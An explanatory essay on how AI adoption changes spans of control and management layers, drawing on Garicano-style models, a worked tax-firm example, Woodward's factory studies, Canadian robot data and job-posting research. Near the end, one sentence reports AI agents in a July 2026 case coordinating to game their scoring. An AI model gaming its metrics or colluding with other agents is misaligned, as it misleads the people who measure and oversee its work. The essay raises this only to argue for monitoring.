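Case-by-case judgment creates supervisory work. Firms can program the decisions they can specify in advance, so the decisions left to human judgment are hard to write into an employment contract or performance target. Agrawal and colleagues therefore expect more subjective evaluation of the people who exercise judgment, which requires an evaluator who understands the work.

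### Garicano's experts

These models have a single decision maker, so they cannot show how many people a firm needs at each level. Luis Garicano's 2000 model deals with firms whose members know different amounts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2023) sets out a simple version before adding AI. Problems vary in difficulty, and workers solve those within their knowledge, so experts never see the routine ones. A worker who gets stuck asks an expert, who spends the same time on the question whether or not they know the answer. Alfred Sloan of General Motors described his job similarly in 1924, saying, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

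This arrangement makes sense when knowledge is tacit, meaning that experts cannot write out in advance what they would do. If they could, workers would follow those instructions instead of asking. The firm chooses how much its workers should know. More knowledgeable workers cost more but ask fewer questions. When communication becomes easier, each question takes less expert time, so the firm can hire less knowledgeable workers and have each expert support more of them.

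Garicano's experts resemble the managers in Galbraith's hierarchy, but they receive problems because of their knowledge rather than their authority, so they don't need to direct anyone.

A simplified formula shows what AI changes:

n = 1 / (k × h × u)

Here n is an expert's span of control. Each worker handles k problems a day and escalates a share u of them to an expert, who takes h days to handle each one. One worker's escalated problems therefore take up a fraction k × h × u of the expert's day, which limits how many workers the expert can support.

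### A worked example

A hypothetical tax-advice firm answers 1,000 questions a day. Each adviser handles one question a day and escalates 20% of their questions to a specialist, who spends a quarter of a day on each escalated question. One specialist can therefore support 1 / (1 × 0.25 × 0.2) = 20 advisers.

The firm then gives its advisers an AI system that does most of the research. They now answer four questions a day and escalate only 10%. The system has made each question easier, but each adviser now escalates two questions every five days instead of one, so one specialist can support only 1 / (4 × 0.25 × 0.1) = 10 advisers. A better system later reduces the escalated share to 2%, and one specialist can then support 50.

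| | Before AI | Early AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions per adviser per day (k) | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Share escalated (u) | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Specialist days per question (h × u) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.005 |
| Advisers per specialist (n) | 20 | 10 | 50 |
| Specialists per 100 advisers | 5 | 10 | 2 |
| Specialists, if output stays at 1,000 questions a day | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| Specialists, if output rises to 4,000 with AI | 50 | 100 | 20 |
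| The same, if specialists also check every unescalated answer | 50 | 172 | 98 |

Specialist time per question falls at both steps, from 0.05 days to 0.025 and then to 0.005. With early AI, however, the number of specialists per adviser doubles, because each adviser handles four times as many questions while specialist time per question only halves. If output stays at 1,000 questions a day, the firm then needs only 250 advisers and 25 specialists, half as many specialists as before.

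Suppose cheaper advice attracts four times as many questions. The firm keeps its 1,000 advisers, but the number of specialists rises from 50 to 100 with early AI, then falls to 20 with better AI. The number of specialists depends on output multiplied by specialist time per question (h × u), not on how many questions each adviser can answer. Early AI halves specialist time per question, so the firm needs extra specialists only if output more than doubles. Better AI cuts that time to a tenth of its original level, so output would have to rise tenfold to bring the number back to 50.

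### Answers that nobody flagged

The calculation so far assumes that advisers know when they need help. But an AI system can give a wrong answer that looks right, and then nobody escalates it. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) explains why an average accuracy score is a poor guide to this risk. He compares a system's knowledge to a bridge with spans of two metres and eight metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is five metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the average they experience is 6.8 metres. Doubling the number of pylons shortens every span, but the walker still spends 80% of the time on the longer ones. Users of a much-improved system may therefore still meet surprising errors in the areas where its knowledge is weakest.

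If the tax firm can't tell which answers are unreliable, it may have specialists check every answer that nobody escalated. Say each check takes about ten minutes, or 0.02 of a working day. At 4,000 questions a day, the firm then needs 172 specialists with early AI and 98 with better AI, compared with 50 before it had any AI. The better system saves specialists much time on escalated questions, but it leaves them more unescalated answers to check.

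Checking also limits how far spans can widen. Even if advisers never escalated anything, checking would take up 0.08 of a specialist's day per adviser, so the span could not exceed 12.5. With the better system, the firm would have to cut each check to less than about four minutes to restore the original span of 20.

Gans shows why information about reliability is valuable. People who know where a system is reliable can use it there and avoid it elsewhere. More accurate confidence scores could therefore reduce staffing more than a more capable model would. If the tax system reported its uncertainty accurately, specialists could check only the tenth of unescalated answers most likely to be wrong, and the firm would need 28 specialists instead of 98.

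### Four places to put the AI

*Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2025) adds validation to Garicano's model. The March 2026 revision compares four designs. A firm can use AI at the worker level or the expert level, and at either level the AI can do the work (automation) or help a person do it (augmentation).

| Design | What the AI does | Who deals with its errors | Knowledge the firm requires of workers |
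|---|---|---|---|
| Worker automation | Completes the easier tasks | Workers check every output | Rises |
| Worker augmentation | Helps workers to solve harder problems | Experts check work beyond the worker's own knowledge | Falls |
| Expert automation | Answers workers' questions | Experts check all work done with its guidance | Falls |
| Expert augmentation | Speeds up experts' answers | Experts redo the consultation by hand | Falls |

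Under worker automation, the firm needs fewer workers, but those who remain must know enough to recognize a wrong output. The firm therefore profits from hiring more knowledgeable workers, who also ask experts fewer questions. In the other designs, help becomes cheaper and the firm can hire people who know less. Two firms that buy the same AI system could therefore change their hiring in opposite directions.

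Xu and colleagues conclude that in all four designs the span of control first shrinks and then grows as AI improves. Under worker automation, the AI first takes over tasks that workers could already do, so the number of workers falls while they continue to send up nearly as many questions. This is the early-AI stage of the tax firm. Later, more knowledgeable workers send up fewer questions, and the number of experts falls faster than the number of workers. If the AI is both very capable and very reliable, the firm hires only people who can solve everything, and the expert layer disappears, although everyone still spends part of the day checking the AI's output.

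In the remaining designs, the early contraction occurs because the less knowledgeable workers ask more questions. Expert time per question eventually falls enough to outweigh the added questions.

The early contraction is less general than this conclusion suggests. Suppose checking an automated task takes 40% of the time needed to do it by hand, correcting an error takes another 80%, and the AI errs in 10% of cases. With the wages and expert time from one of the paper's illustrations, the formulas for worker automation give a span of 3.37 before AI. The span falls only slightly, to a minimum of 3.25 when the AI does 36% of tasks, and passes 10 when the AI does 90%. If workers could already solve more than half of all problems before AI, the span does not contract. In that case, so few questions remain that a small gain in knowledge removes a large share of them, and the number of experts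 falls quickly.

For both kinds of augmentation, the opposite condition applies, and the span contracts only if workers used to solve more than half of all problems themselves. In that case, a small loss of knowledge causes a proportionally large increase in questions. Expert automation is the only design in which adoption always narrows the span. In an example with a 10% error rate, the span drops from 3.6 to 2.1 when the firm adopts the AI. Even an AI that can answer every question raises it only to 3.8, because experts still have to check the work.

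Xu and colleagues also hold the firm's output fixed. When the span shrinks in their model, there are more experts per worker, but whether the total number of experts rises depends on the design. Any growth in business would increase that total, as at the tax firm.

### A whole economy, and a limit on spans

Ide and Talamàs study an economy in which people change jobs and wages adjust. All AI agents have the same knowledge, and their effect depends on whether that knowledge is closer to a worker's (basic AI) or an expert's (advanced AI). If a basic AI can work independently, it does routine work cheaply, which increases demand for people who can solve the problems it can't, and some workers become experts. An advanced AI can do the experts' job, so some experts move to routine work. The same AI could be basic in a rich country and advanced in a poorer one where people have had less opportunity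 to acquire knowledge.

AI's effect on an expert's span, the number of workers or AI agents the expert supports, depends on how advanced the AI is and how much the expert knows. With an advanced AI, those who remain experts have wider spans. With a basic AI, spans widen for the least knowledgeable experts but narrow for the most knowledgeable, who now support AI agents instead of the best human workers. In one of the paper's illustrations, the top expert supports about 8.5 people before AI and 3.5 AI agents afterwards. An average across the economy could hide both the widening and the narrowing.

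Ide and Talamàs also consider AI that can only give advice, whether for technical reasons or because of regulation. It helps the least knowledgeable people most, but total output is lower than with AI that can work independently. In their model, a rule that keeps AI in an advisory role therefore reduces output without improving safety, because an agent either solves a problem or passes it on, and the AI never makes mistakes that somebody else has to find. Leaving out such mistakes probably matters most for the experts who support AI agents, since they would also have to check the work that the agents did not pass on.

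Farach, whose cap on spans depends on how much of a manager's time each worker must take, gives a formula for how that time falls as the firm acquires more AI:

c = f + (c₀ − f) / (1 + γK)

Here c₀ is the share of a manager's time that each worker takes before AI, f is the floor on that share, K is the amount of AI, and γ is how effectively the AI saves time. With c₀ at 30%, a manager can support 3.3 workers before AI. If γK rises to 10, the manager can support 12.2 workers with a floor of 6%, or 36.7 with no floor. With the 6% floor, the number can never exceed 16.7.

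Spans never shrink in this model. Farach's c is the expert time each worker takes, which is k × h × u in the tax firm example. There, it doubled with early AI because advisers were answering more questions. Farach rules out such an increase by assuming that AI only reduces c. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* also predicts flatter firms, but its proof requires that a firm with more layers than the best all-human one can drop a layer without raising its costs, and its model leaves out how exceptions move upward. Neither result is much help in understanding a firm whose experts are short of time because AI has made everyone else faster.

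Farach's floor consists of important decisions whose alternatives the firm cannot easily try out first. If a newspaper's AI tools can draft ten versions of a headline and test them on readers, an editor hardly needs to choose. The editor still has to decide whether to run a contested story, because the paper can't unpublish it and start again. To limit how many people a manager can supervise, the floor has to grow with each additional worker. A project that takes a fixed amount of a manager's time, however many people work on it, does not limit that number in the same way. The tax firm's checking does grow with each worker, because every adviser adds answers that specialists must read.

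### Can experts find the errors?

Xu and colleagues assume that a person checks AI work wherever an error could pass unnoticed, and that the check catches every error. These assumptions make unreliable systems look surprisingly useful. With the checking and correction times used above, automating tasks that the workers could already do is worthwhile even if the AI gets nearly three-quarters of them wrong.

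Real checkers miss some errors, and may miss a larger share as errors become rarer. Xu and colleagues cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who found that keeping people vigilant can become more expensive as AI improves. The tax firm's figures suggest why managers might stop trying. If 1% of unescalated answers are wrong, even a perfect checker needs two days of specialist time to find each error. If 0.1% are wrong, the checker needs twenty days. That time is worth spending if the error would bankrupt a client, but not if it would lead to a small refund.

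Firms also learn of some errors without an expert. Customers may well complain if an insurer wrongly refuses their claims, but probably won't if it overpays them. Complaints would therefore reduce the need to check refusals more than the need to check payments. A firm that relied on complaints would get a biased estimate of its system's accuracy.

Experts may also become harder to find. Validation requires people who could have done the work themselves, and Xu and colleagues cite research by Siderius and colleagues (2026) on how relying on AI can erode that expertise. If the tax firm hires fewer junior advisers, or lets the system do their research, it may have trouble finding specialists in ten years. A model cannot capture this shortage if it assumes that firms can buy any level of knowledge at a set wage.

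### Can AI do the validating?

Suppose a second AI system reads every unescalated answer at the tax firm and sends the most doubtful 5% to a specialist. With better AI and 4,000 questions a day, the firm would need about 24 specialists instead of 98, and the span would widen from 10 to 42. Most of the extra staff in the validation example are therefore needed only because the example assumes that people must do all the checking.

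The saving is safe only if the second system catches the errors the first one missed. If 1% of unescalated answers are wrong, the firm produces about 39 hidden errors a day. A checker that misses a tenth of them lets about four through. If both systems learned from similar data and the checker misses 60%, about 24 get through. In Ide and Talamàs's model, an AI expert cannot help an AI worker because all the AI agents have the same knowledge. That assumption is too pessimistic for work in which checking is easier than doing, such as confirming that a cited tax ruling exists, but it is closer to the truth when both systems misinterpret the same ambiguous law. The firm would still need people to check a sample of answers to find out how often both systems fail together.

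### Will judgment stay human?

Agrawal and colleagues assumed in 2019 that only people could work out what outcomes are worth, but they also described how that might change. A system that watches a human operator for long enough can learn to predict the operator's choices. Developers of self-driving cars have trained systems this way on millions of kilometres of human driving. When the middle band of cases expands and people decide more of them, their decisions become examples from which a machine can learn to take over.

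*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) builds on this possibility. It argues that as machines become able to match situations to actions themselves, verification replaces judgment as the lasting constraint. The central problem is then whether the person who delegates a task can tell that the machine did it properly. The insurer would have fewer handlers deciding difficult claims, and a greater share of its human work would be validation. If AI could also do most of the validating, that human work would shrink too.

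A system that learns judgment from past decisions reproduces the priorities behind them. If the insurer's handlers were harsh with late claims in a year when executives wanted to cut costs, the system may stay harsh after the executives change their minds. Somebody has to notice the mismatch and have the authority to correct it. Farach acknowledges that the floor on managers' time may reflect accountability as well as skill. If it does, better models will not lower it, because a person must still answer for the decisions however well the machine predicts and judges.

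## What earlier automation did to management

Studies of earlier automation have found both more managers and fewer in automated workplaces. In Essex in the 1950s, the most automated factories had almost three times as many managers per employee as the least automated. In Canada, workplaces that bought robots lost nearly half their managers between 2001 and 2006. The results differ partly because the researchers measured different things and partly because the machines left different work for people to do.

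### Woodward's factories

The sociologist Joan Woodward directed a research unit that opened in 1953 at the South East Essex Technical College. She wanted to know whether firms that followed the textbook rules of management did better than others. Her team studied 100 of the 110 manufacturers in the area that had at least 100 employees. She could see no pattern in how the firms were organized until she sorted them by how they made their products.

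Unit producers made single items or small batches to a customer's order, as a shipyard does. Mass producers ran assembly lines or large batches. Process plants, such as chemical works, made their product in a continuous flow. Woodward ranked these three types by technical complexity, meaning how far a firm could control production and predict its results.

| | Unit | Mass | Process |
|---|---|---|---|
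| Levels of management (median) | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| Managers to total staff | 1 to 23 | 1 to 16 | 1 to 8 |
| Workers per first-line supervisor (average) | 23 | 48 | 15 |

In a firm of 1,000 people, these ratios would mean about 43 managers in unit production, 63 in mass production and 125 in a process plant. By contrast, first-line supervisors' spans of control widened in mass production and narrowed again in process plants. Some mass-production supervisors had as many as 90 workers (Meier and Bohte, 2003, *Span of Control and Public Organizations*). One person can direct that many people if they all repeat a few simple tasks. In a process plant, machinery does the repetitive work, and a small crew watches the instruments and handles problems.

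The ratio of managers to staff goes up when workers leave, even if nobody hires another manager, as at the invented insurer. Its rise is therefore weaker evidence of added management than the doubling in the number of management levels, which departures alone wouldn't cause. But Woodward's figures compare different factories rather than following any one factory through automation. A chemical works differs from a shipyard in its hazards and in the cost of stopping production, and either difference could call for more management.

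### Replications and doubts

Later researchers confirmed Woodward's pattern of spans more often than her explanation for it. Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, describe the pattern as widely replicated and try to explain it with data from 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey. The size of the operation and the complexity of its tasks explained the differences in spans, while Woodward's production types and a direct measure of how automatic the machinery was explained little. A supervisor in a car factory may have had 48 workers because the factory was large and the jobs were simple.

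If Collins and Hull are right, a firm can predict its spans of control better from the work AI leaves for people than from how advanced the AI is. The invented insurer kept ten handlers under each team leader, but the harder claims they now receive might well reduce that number. Collins and Hull studied only first-line supervisors, so their result doesn't challenge Woodward's finding that process plants had more levels of management.

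Woodward also reported that the successful firms in each group had structures close to the group's average. Meier and Bohte tested this claim on 678 Texas school districts over four years. Administrators supervised 13.8 teachers on average, but the figure ranged from 3 to 30.5. They predicted each district's spans from its size, its staff turnover, and its mix of students and jobs. They then checked whether the gap between predicted and actual spans was related to students' test scores, allowing for poverty, race, teachers' pay and class size.

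Districts further from the average scored better, which is the opposite of what Woodward's claim implies. Districts with more teachers per administrator also scored better, but only by about one point for every ten extra teachers. The result may not apply to factories, because teachers are professionals who work with little direct supervision. But it suggests that a firm can't find the right number of supervisors by copying its industry's average.

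Meier and Bohte also found that administrators supervised fewer teachers in districts that employed a wider mix of occupations and in districts where more teachers left each year. Installing an AI system brings engineers and validators into a department of claims handlers, and it may also cause some handlers to leave. If firms behave like these districts, spans should narrow during the transition.

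### The forecast that computers would thin out middle management

In 1958, Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler predicted in the *Harvard Business Review* that by the 1980s, computers and mathematical methods of decision-making would let senior executives take back decisions they had delegated. They expected programs to govern much of what middle managers did, so many of those jobs would lose status and pay. A smaller group would move up to join the executives in planning and research.

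Drucker recalled forecasts that went further, in which computers or top managers would make every decision from a "total information system" by 1980. Companies failed to build such systems in the 1960s. Middle management then boomed, but companies were also expanding into new products and countries, so the boom does not show that computers created the jobs.

*Computing and Organizations*, Paul Attewell and James Rule's 1984 review of research on computerized offices, found the evidence fragmentary and mixed, including on whether computers centralize decisions. *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, by Alain Pinsonneault and Kenneth Kraemer (1993), proposed that results differ depending on who controls both computing and other major decisions. Top executives with that control use computers to cut middle managers, while middle managers with it use computers in ways that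 add to their own numbers. This fits Child's argument that powerful people choose an organization's structure, and it implies that the same software could have opposite effects at two firms.

Management hierarchies did eventually flatten somewhat. *The Flattening Firm* (Rajan and Wulf, 2003) tracked senior managers at more than 300 large American companies from 1986 to 1998. The average number of managers reporting directly to the chief executive rose from 4.4 to 8.2. The number of positions between the chief executive and the heads of divisions fell by more than a quarter, and about 20% fewer firms had a chief operating officer.

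Leavitt and Whisler had expected executives to take back authority, but Rajan and Wulf found that it moved in both directions. Chief executives gained direct contact with more of the people running the business, while division heads became company officers more often and received higher pay as they moved closer to the top. Rajan and Wulf suggest information technology, stronger competition and better corporate governance as possible causes, but do not test them in detail. Their data cover only the top of each company, not the supervisors in its offices and factories.

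### Finding out and asking

The studies of computerized offices may have conflicted because computers do two things that affect managers differently. *The Distinct Effects of Information Technology and Communication Technology on Firm Organization* (Bloom, Garicano and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes technology that makes it easier to find something out from technology that makes it easier to ask someone. With the first, a nurse can diagnose complaints that once needed a doctor. With the second, an ambassador who once had to make decisions about war and peace alone can call the ministry, and so decides much less.

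Bloom and colleagues derive two effects from Garicano's model. Better information lets workers solve more problems themselves, so each manager can support more workers. Better communication makes each question quicker to answer, but it also gives the firm less reason to train its workers, so they ask more questions.

Better communication can therefore either widen or narrow spans of control. At the tax-advice firm before AI, each specialist supported 20 advisers, who escalated 20% of their questions. Suppose better communication halves the time a specialist spends on each question. If advisers now escalate 30%, a specialist can support about 27 of them. If they escalate 50%, the number falls to 16. In both cases, advisers resolve a smaller share of questions themselves.

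Bloom and colleagues tested the theory by combining records of firms' software with a telephone survey of plant managers (described in an earlier draft, Bloom, Garicano and colleagues 2010). The sample covered about 1,000 manufacturers in the United States and seven European countries. Interviewers asked, for instance, how much a plant manager could invest without approval from headquarters, and whether workers or managers set the pace of work.

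Plant managers had about a fifth of a standard deviation more autonomy in firms that used enterprise resource planning (ERP), software that brings data on orders, stocks and finances into one system. They had less autonomy, by almost the same amount, in firms with an intranet. Where firms used computer-aided design and manufacturing, production workers had more autonomy and plant managers had more people reporting directly to them. Intranets seemed to reduce production workers' autonomy too, but that estimate was not statistically significant.

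Firms that already trusted their plant managers might have been more likely to buy ERP. To account for this, Bloom and colleagues used each firm's distance from Walldorf, the German town where SAP, the leading ERP vendor, began. European firms closer to Walldorf were more likely to have ERP, and this distance should not otherwise affect how much a firm delegates. The estimated effect on autonomy was much larger with this method, but less precise.

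An AI system can do both jobs. When it shows a claims handler whether a roofer's quotation is high, it works like ERP and leaves the decision with the handler. It can also condense a long file so that the head of claims can decide in a minute, which moves the decision up, as an intranet does. A firm that uses one system for both purposes could delegate some decisions more and others less.

AI can also do the handler's task itself. Bloom and colleagues' 2010 draft treats this kind of automation as a separate case. If a machine takes over the routine tasks, workers make fewer decisions, but each worker still brings managers the same hard problems, so each manager supervises as many workers as before. This holds only if workers don't use the time they save to take on more cases. The tax firm's advisers did take on more, so each manager there supervised fewer people at first.

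### Robots in Canadian firms

Canada makes few industrial robots, so customs records show which firms bought them. Dixon (2020), in *The Employment Consequences of Robots*, linked these records to tax data and government surveys of workplaces. Dixon, Hong and Wu (2021) published the research as *The Robot Revolution*.

Dixon estimates that firms employed about 14% more people five years after adopting robots than in the year before adoption. But in the survey of almost 4,000 workplaces, robot adopters had 53% as many managers in 2006 as in 2001, compared with 95% at other workplaces. The adopters hired fewer managers and lost more of those they had, and the remaining managers supervised more people.

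Firms that bought robots had fewer managers afterwards, and those managers had less authority. Decisions about training moved down to workers, while decisions about production technology moved up to owners or headquarters. The firms put more emphasis on quality than before, but no more on reducing labour costs. This makes it less likely that they bought robots as part of an existing plan to cut managers.

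Dixon's main explanation is that robots make production more consistent. A robot can repeat a complicated weld for hours without getting tired, and it doesn't manipulate production quotas. Managers had spent much of their time watching for human error and poor effort, so robots left them with less to do. A second explanation is that firms employed fewer middle-skilled workers, such as machinists, and more people at both ends of the skill range. Low-skilled work is often standardized and easy to monitor, and highly skilled staff may need less direction. The data do not show how much each factor contributed.

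Dixon's figures also don't show whether oversight fell as much as line management did. A quality engineer who supervises nobody would count as a highly skilled non-manager, a group that grew. If a workplace replaced two foremen with an engineer who audits the robots' output, the figures would show only two fewer managers and one more highly skilled non-manager.

This result can be reconciled with Woodward's. Her process plants had many managers relative to their staff, partly because they needed few production workers. The Canadian firms lost managers but gained production workers, so their ratio of managers to staff fell. The machines also affected supervision differently. The robots took over separate, repetitive tasks and made their results more uniform. In a chemical works, a fault in one part can stop the whole plant, so the firm has good reason to employ more people to anticipate and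 deal with faults.

### Errors that look right

Robots reduced the need for supervision partly because their failures are usually easy to detect. A worker who doesn't know how to weld can use a gauge to check a weld against its specification. But when an AI system misreads an exclusion in a travel insurance policy, the refusal letter it writes is as fluent as a correct one. To find the mistake, someone who understands insurance has to read the policy and the claim.

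Earlier office software sometimes produced believable errors too. The British Post Office prosecuted hundreds of people who ran its branches because its accounting system, Horizon, showed shortfalls that did not exist. But such faults occur when software doesn't do what its programmers intended, and engineers can correct the code once they find them. An AI system makes some wrong predictions even when it is working normally, so one that is right 99% of the time will still misjudge one case in a hundred.

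Finding such errors can cost more than the machine saves in supervision, as it would at the tax firm if specialists checked every answer. No comparable cost appears in the studies of ERP and robots, because ERP mostly retrieves what people have entered and a robot's work can be measured.

Dixon's point that robots have no interests of their own is also less reassuring for AI agents. Nobody has to watch a welding robot for attempts to cheat on its targets, but the AI agents in the July 2026 case coordinated to game their scoring. A firm that uses such agents may need some of the monitoring that robots made unnecessary.

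Woodward's process plants are probably the closest of these cases to a firm that runs on AI, since people there mostly watched a system that did the work. But their operators had an advantage, because a thermometer measures a reactor's temperature whether or not the controls are working properly. An AI's confidence score usually comes from the system that made the prediction, so it can be wrong for the same reasons as the prediction.

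In work where errors quickly become obvious, AI should therefore affect management much as robots did. If a warehouse system sends a parcel to the wrong depot, the staff there will notice even if they don't know how the system works. Where only an expert can recognize an error, a firm may still lose supervisors, but it will also need people to validate the output.

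## Statistical studies of firms that adopted AI

Researchers who study large numbers of firms disagree about whether AI adoption goes with more or fewer managers. Of four recent studies of American firms, one found that heavier adopters of AI advertised for more managers. The other three found signs of flatter firms, with fewer managers relative to other staff. The researchers used different records and different measures of AI, and none counted the people who check AI output.

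### More vacancies for managers

In *AI adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, Alekseeva, Azar and colleagues (2024) studied US job postings from 2010 to 2022. They measured each firm's AI adoption by the demand for AI skills in its postings, and found that firms with more adoption advertised for more managers. Giné, one of the researchers, reports in *AI is increasing demand for managers* that the sample contained 375 million postings, and that each extra percentage point of AI adoption went with 2.5% to 7.5% more managerial vacancies. Managers' share of vacancies also rose, by 0.4% to 1.4%.

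The relationship was strongest in manufacturing and at firms that spend heavily on research and development. It was unclear in finance, possibly because financial firms had already automated so much. An insurer therefore can't assume the average result applies to it.

The published version, *Artificial intelligence adoption and the demand for managerial expertise*, also describes the skills these firms wanted from managers. Demand shifted towards stakeholder management, creativity and sales management, and away from budgeting, planning, staff management and customer service. Little of this is obviously oversight. Stakeholder management might include getting lawyers and engineers to agree on a threshold, as Galbraith's integrators would, but it also covers keeping suppliers and investors happy. The shift away from staff management suggests that some of the new managers direct few people, so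 the extra vacancies may not have added much line management either.

The 2024 draft concluded that AI "drives" demand for managers, but the published version reports only that the two are related. The weaker wording is safer because a manufacturer that launches a new product may advertise for machine-learning engineers and managers in the same year, even if neither kind of hiring causes the other.

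### Fewer managers among the staff

*Firm Investments in Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Changes in Workforce Composition* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2022) uses a résumé database that covered 42% of US employment in 2010 and 63% in 2018. Résumés show who works at a firm, including people it promoted or gained by acquiring another company, and who has left. The study covers listed firms outside the technology sector, to focus on firms that use AI rather than sell it.

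The researchers measured AI investment by the growth in the share of employees with AI skills. To identify those skills, they scored each skill by the share of job postings asking for it that also contained a core term such as "machine learning". "Recurrent neural network" scored 0.965, and Microsoft Office scored 0.003. They then searched the résumés for the 67 highest-scoring terms.

Babina and colleagues sorted employees into three bands and compared each firm's structure in 2010 and 2018. Nearly 70% of employees were junior, a band that included experienced people who managed nobody. About 20% were team leaders or middle managers, and 11% were senior managers. For each standard deviation of extra AI investment, the junior share rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the middle share fell by 0.8 points and the senior share by 0.7. These are sizeable changes, since the average firm's junior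 share rose by only 0.18 points over the whole period.

The result stayed the same when the researchers controlled for sales growth, which could lead firms both to invest in AI and to hire many junior staff. Some universities were strong in AI research long before companies took much interest in it, and firms that already employed many science and engineering graduates of those universities could recruit AI specialists more easily. The researchers found that AI investment resulting from this advantage was also associated with flatter hierarchies, even after they controlled for the universities' general prestige and their strength in other areas of computer science. This makes it more likely that AI investment caused the flattening.

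The share of employees who are managers can fall without the number of managers falling. A firm with 1,000 employees and the average share of managers, 31%, has 310 managers of some kind. If AI investment lowers that share to 29.5%, the firm will have 310 managers again once it grows to about 1,050 employees. Babina and colleagues, citing earlier work, report that firms investing in AI grew, so some may have ended up with more managers than before. By contrast, the number of managers fell at the Canadian workplaces that bought robots.

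Farach cites another study, of more than 3,100 public firms, that also found fewer layers of management after AI adoption.

### Job postings after ChatGPT

The release of ChatGPT on November 30, 2022 surprised most employers, which makes it useful for a before-and-after comparison. *Skill Deprioritization*, by Devigili, Yilmaz and colleagues, examines the job postings of 1,820 listed US companies in the 12 months before and after the release. The researchers did not know which companies used ChatGPT, so they compared 966 companies in industries where language models can do many of the tasks, such as banking and insurance, with 854 in less exposed industries, such as trucking. They treated any extra change in the exposed industries as the effect of ChatGPT.

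They then counted postings that asked for particular organizing skills. The ranges below are 95% confidence intervals worked out from the study's standard errors.

| Skill in the posting | Estimated change | Range | Change after allowing for total hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing work into tasks | −23% | −32% to −12% | −22% |
| Coordination | −21% | −33% to −7% | −20% |
| Monitoring employees | −23% | −34% to −11% | −25% |
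| Handling operational exceptions | −19% | −30% to −6% | −24% |
| Resolving conflicts | −20% | −38% to +3% | −19% |

Companies that cut all hiring would ask for fewer of every skill, so the last column adjusts for this. The article's main text mentions only coordination and task division as results that hold after the adjustment, but the estimates in its appendix show that the results for monitoring and operational exceptions hold too. The monitoring result is a little less secure than the others because it was no longer statistically significant in one check that compared 397 exposed companies with 397 otherwise similar ones.

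Devigili and colleagues report no significant change in demand for conflict resolution and suggest that firms still rely on human judgment there, which would fit Daft and Lengel's argument that data can't settle disputes over what a situation means. But the study can't show that firms treated conflict resolution differently from operational exceptions. The estimated falls in demand for the two skills are about the same size, and the fall for conflict resolution misses statistical significance only because the estimate is less precise.

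In this study, "monitoring" means watching and appraising employees, not machinery or systems, so a job posting for someone to audit an AI claims system would not count. "Operational exceptions" is much broader than the cases an AI system passes to a person. The category includes repairing laptops, responding to oil spills and "problem solving". The study gives good evidence about the skills of line managers but almost none about validation.

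The exposed companies also advertised for about a quarter fewer managers than expected, given how many other staff they were seeking. Devigili and colleagues interpret this as a sign of wider spans of control and explain it by modeling each manager's work as a queue. Employees bring problems at random times and wait longer if some problems take much more time than others.

Suppose a manager is busy 80% of the day and the average problem takes ten minutes. If most problems are short but a few are very long, as the model assumes, employees wait an average of 40 minutes for help. If every problem takes exactly ten minutes, they wait an average of 20 minutes, and the manager could take on 11% more employees before the wait returned to 40. AI could therefore let managers supervise more people by making problems more similar in length, as well as by resolving some of them. At the invented insurer,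 however, the system took the easy claims and left the hard ones, which may make the remaining problems vary more in length.

Devigili and colleagues warn that their results are early signals of what firms expected from generative AI, not direct evidence that firms had reorganized. A company that stopped advertising for supervisors in 2023 may have found in 2024 that it still needed them. US interest rates also rose steeply between March 2022 and July 2023, during the study period, which may have affected hiring at banks and software companies more than at trucking companies. The results were similar without information and professional services firms, but banks and insurers remained in the exposed group.

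The timing somewhat supports their interpretation. Demand for monitoring fell by about 15% in the first three months, a drop that was not statistically significant. The drop reached 25% after OpenAI released the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. Devigili and colleagues attribute the difference to the better model, although companies had also had more time to react.

### Startups built around AI

An established company that adopts AI already has managers and may keep them for reasons unrelated to the work, whereas a new company can choose its structure from the beginning. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) compared startups built around AI with others of the same age and industry. Their sample included companies that joined the startup programme Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024 (2,891 companies, according to Buteau's *The rise of the AI native firm*) and other US startups with venture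 capital.

The AI-native startups had 25% fewer employees than the other startups, and managers' share of the staff was about 15% lower, which implies roughly 36% fewer managers per company. Their hierarchies were also half a seniority level flatter, yet investors valued the AI-native companies about as highly as the others.

The AI startups may be flatter partly because they are smaller, since a company of 15 people needs fewer levels of management than one of 20, whatever technology it uses. The comparison also can't show what would happen to an existing firm that adopted AI, because these startups never had the extra managers to begin with. Founders may also call a company an AI startup to attract investors, which would make the comparison less reliable.

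Kim and Koning distinguish between using AI inside the company and building it into the product, and find that building it into the product is a primary way these startups grow without large teams. According to Buteau's summary, startups whose postings mentioned tools such as ChatGPT were not smaller or flatter than others. Buteau gives the example of Gamma, whose software makes presentations. Its staff of about 30 serves millions of users, who type a request and then revise the slides themselves.

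At a design agency, employees would produce each presentation and a manager might approve it. Gamma's customers do the checking themselves, so the customer has to notice if an AI-generated slide contains a wrong sales figure. Some of the oversight missing from Gamma's staff records may therefore have moved to its customers, where a study of its employees would not detect it.

### Junior and senior staff

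Babina and colleagues found that the share of junior staff rose with AI investment, but Kim and Koning found that the share of entry-level workers was about 15% lower at AI-native startups. HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?* reports that difference as roughly four percentage points. The share of senior workers at these startups was about 20% higher, according to The Next Web's *AI-native startups hire fewer juniors and more elites, Harvard study finds*.

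Most of this contradiction comes from different meanings of "junior". An engineer with ten years' experience who manages nobody belongs to Babina's junior band, but is not an entry-level worker. Babina's study also found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's AI investment was associated with job postings that required more experience and about half a year more education. The share of employees without a college education fell by about seven percentage points.

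Both studies are therefore consistent with firms hiring more qualified people who don't manage anyone. This also explains how AI-native startups can have more senior staff but fewer managers. Such people would be well placed to check AI output, but neither study shows how much time they spend doing so.

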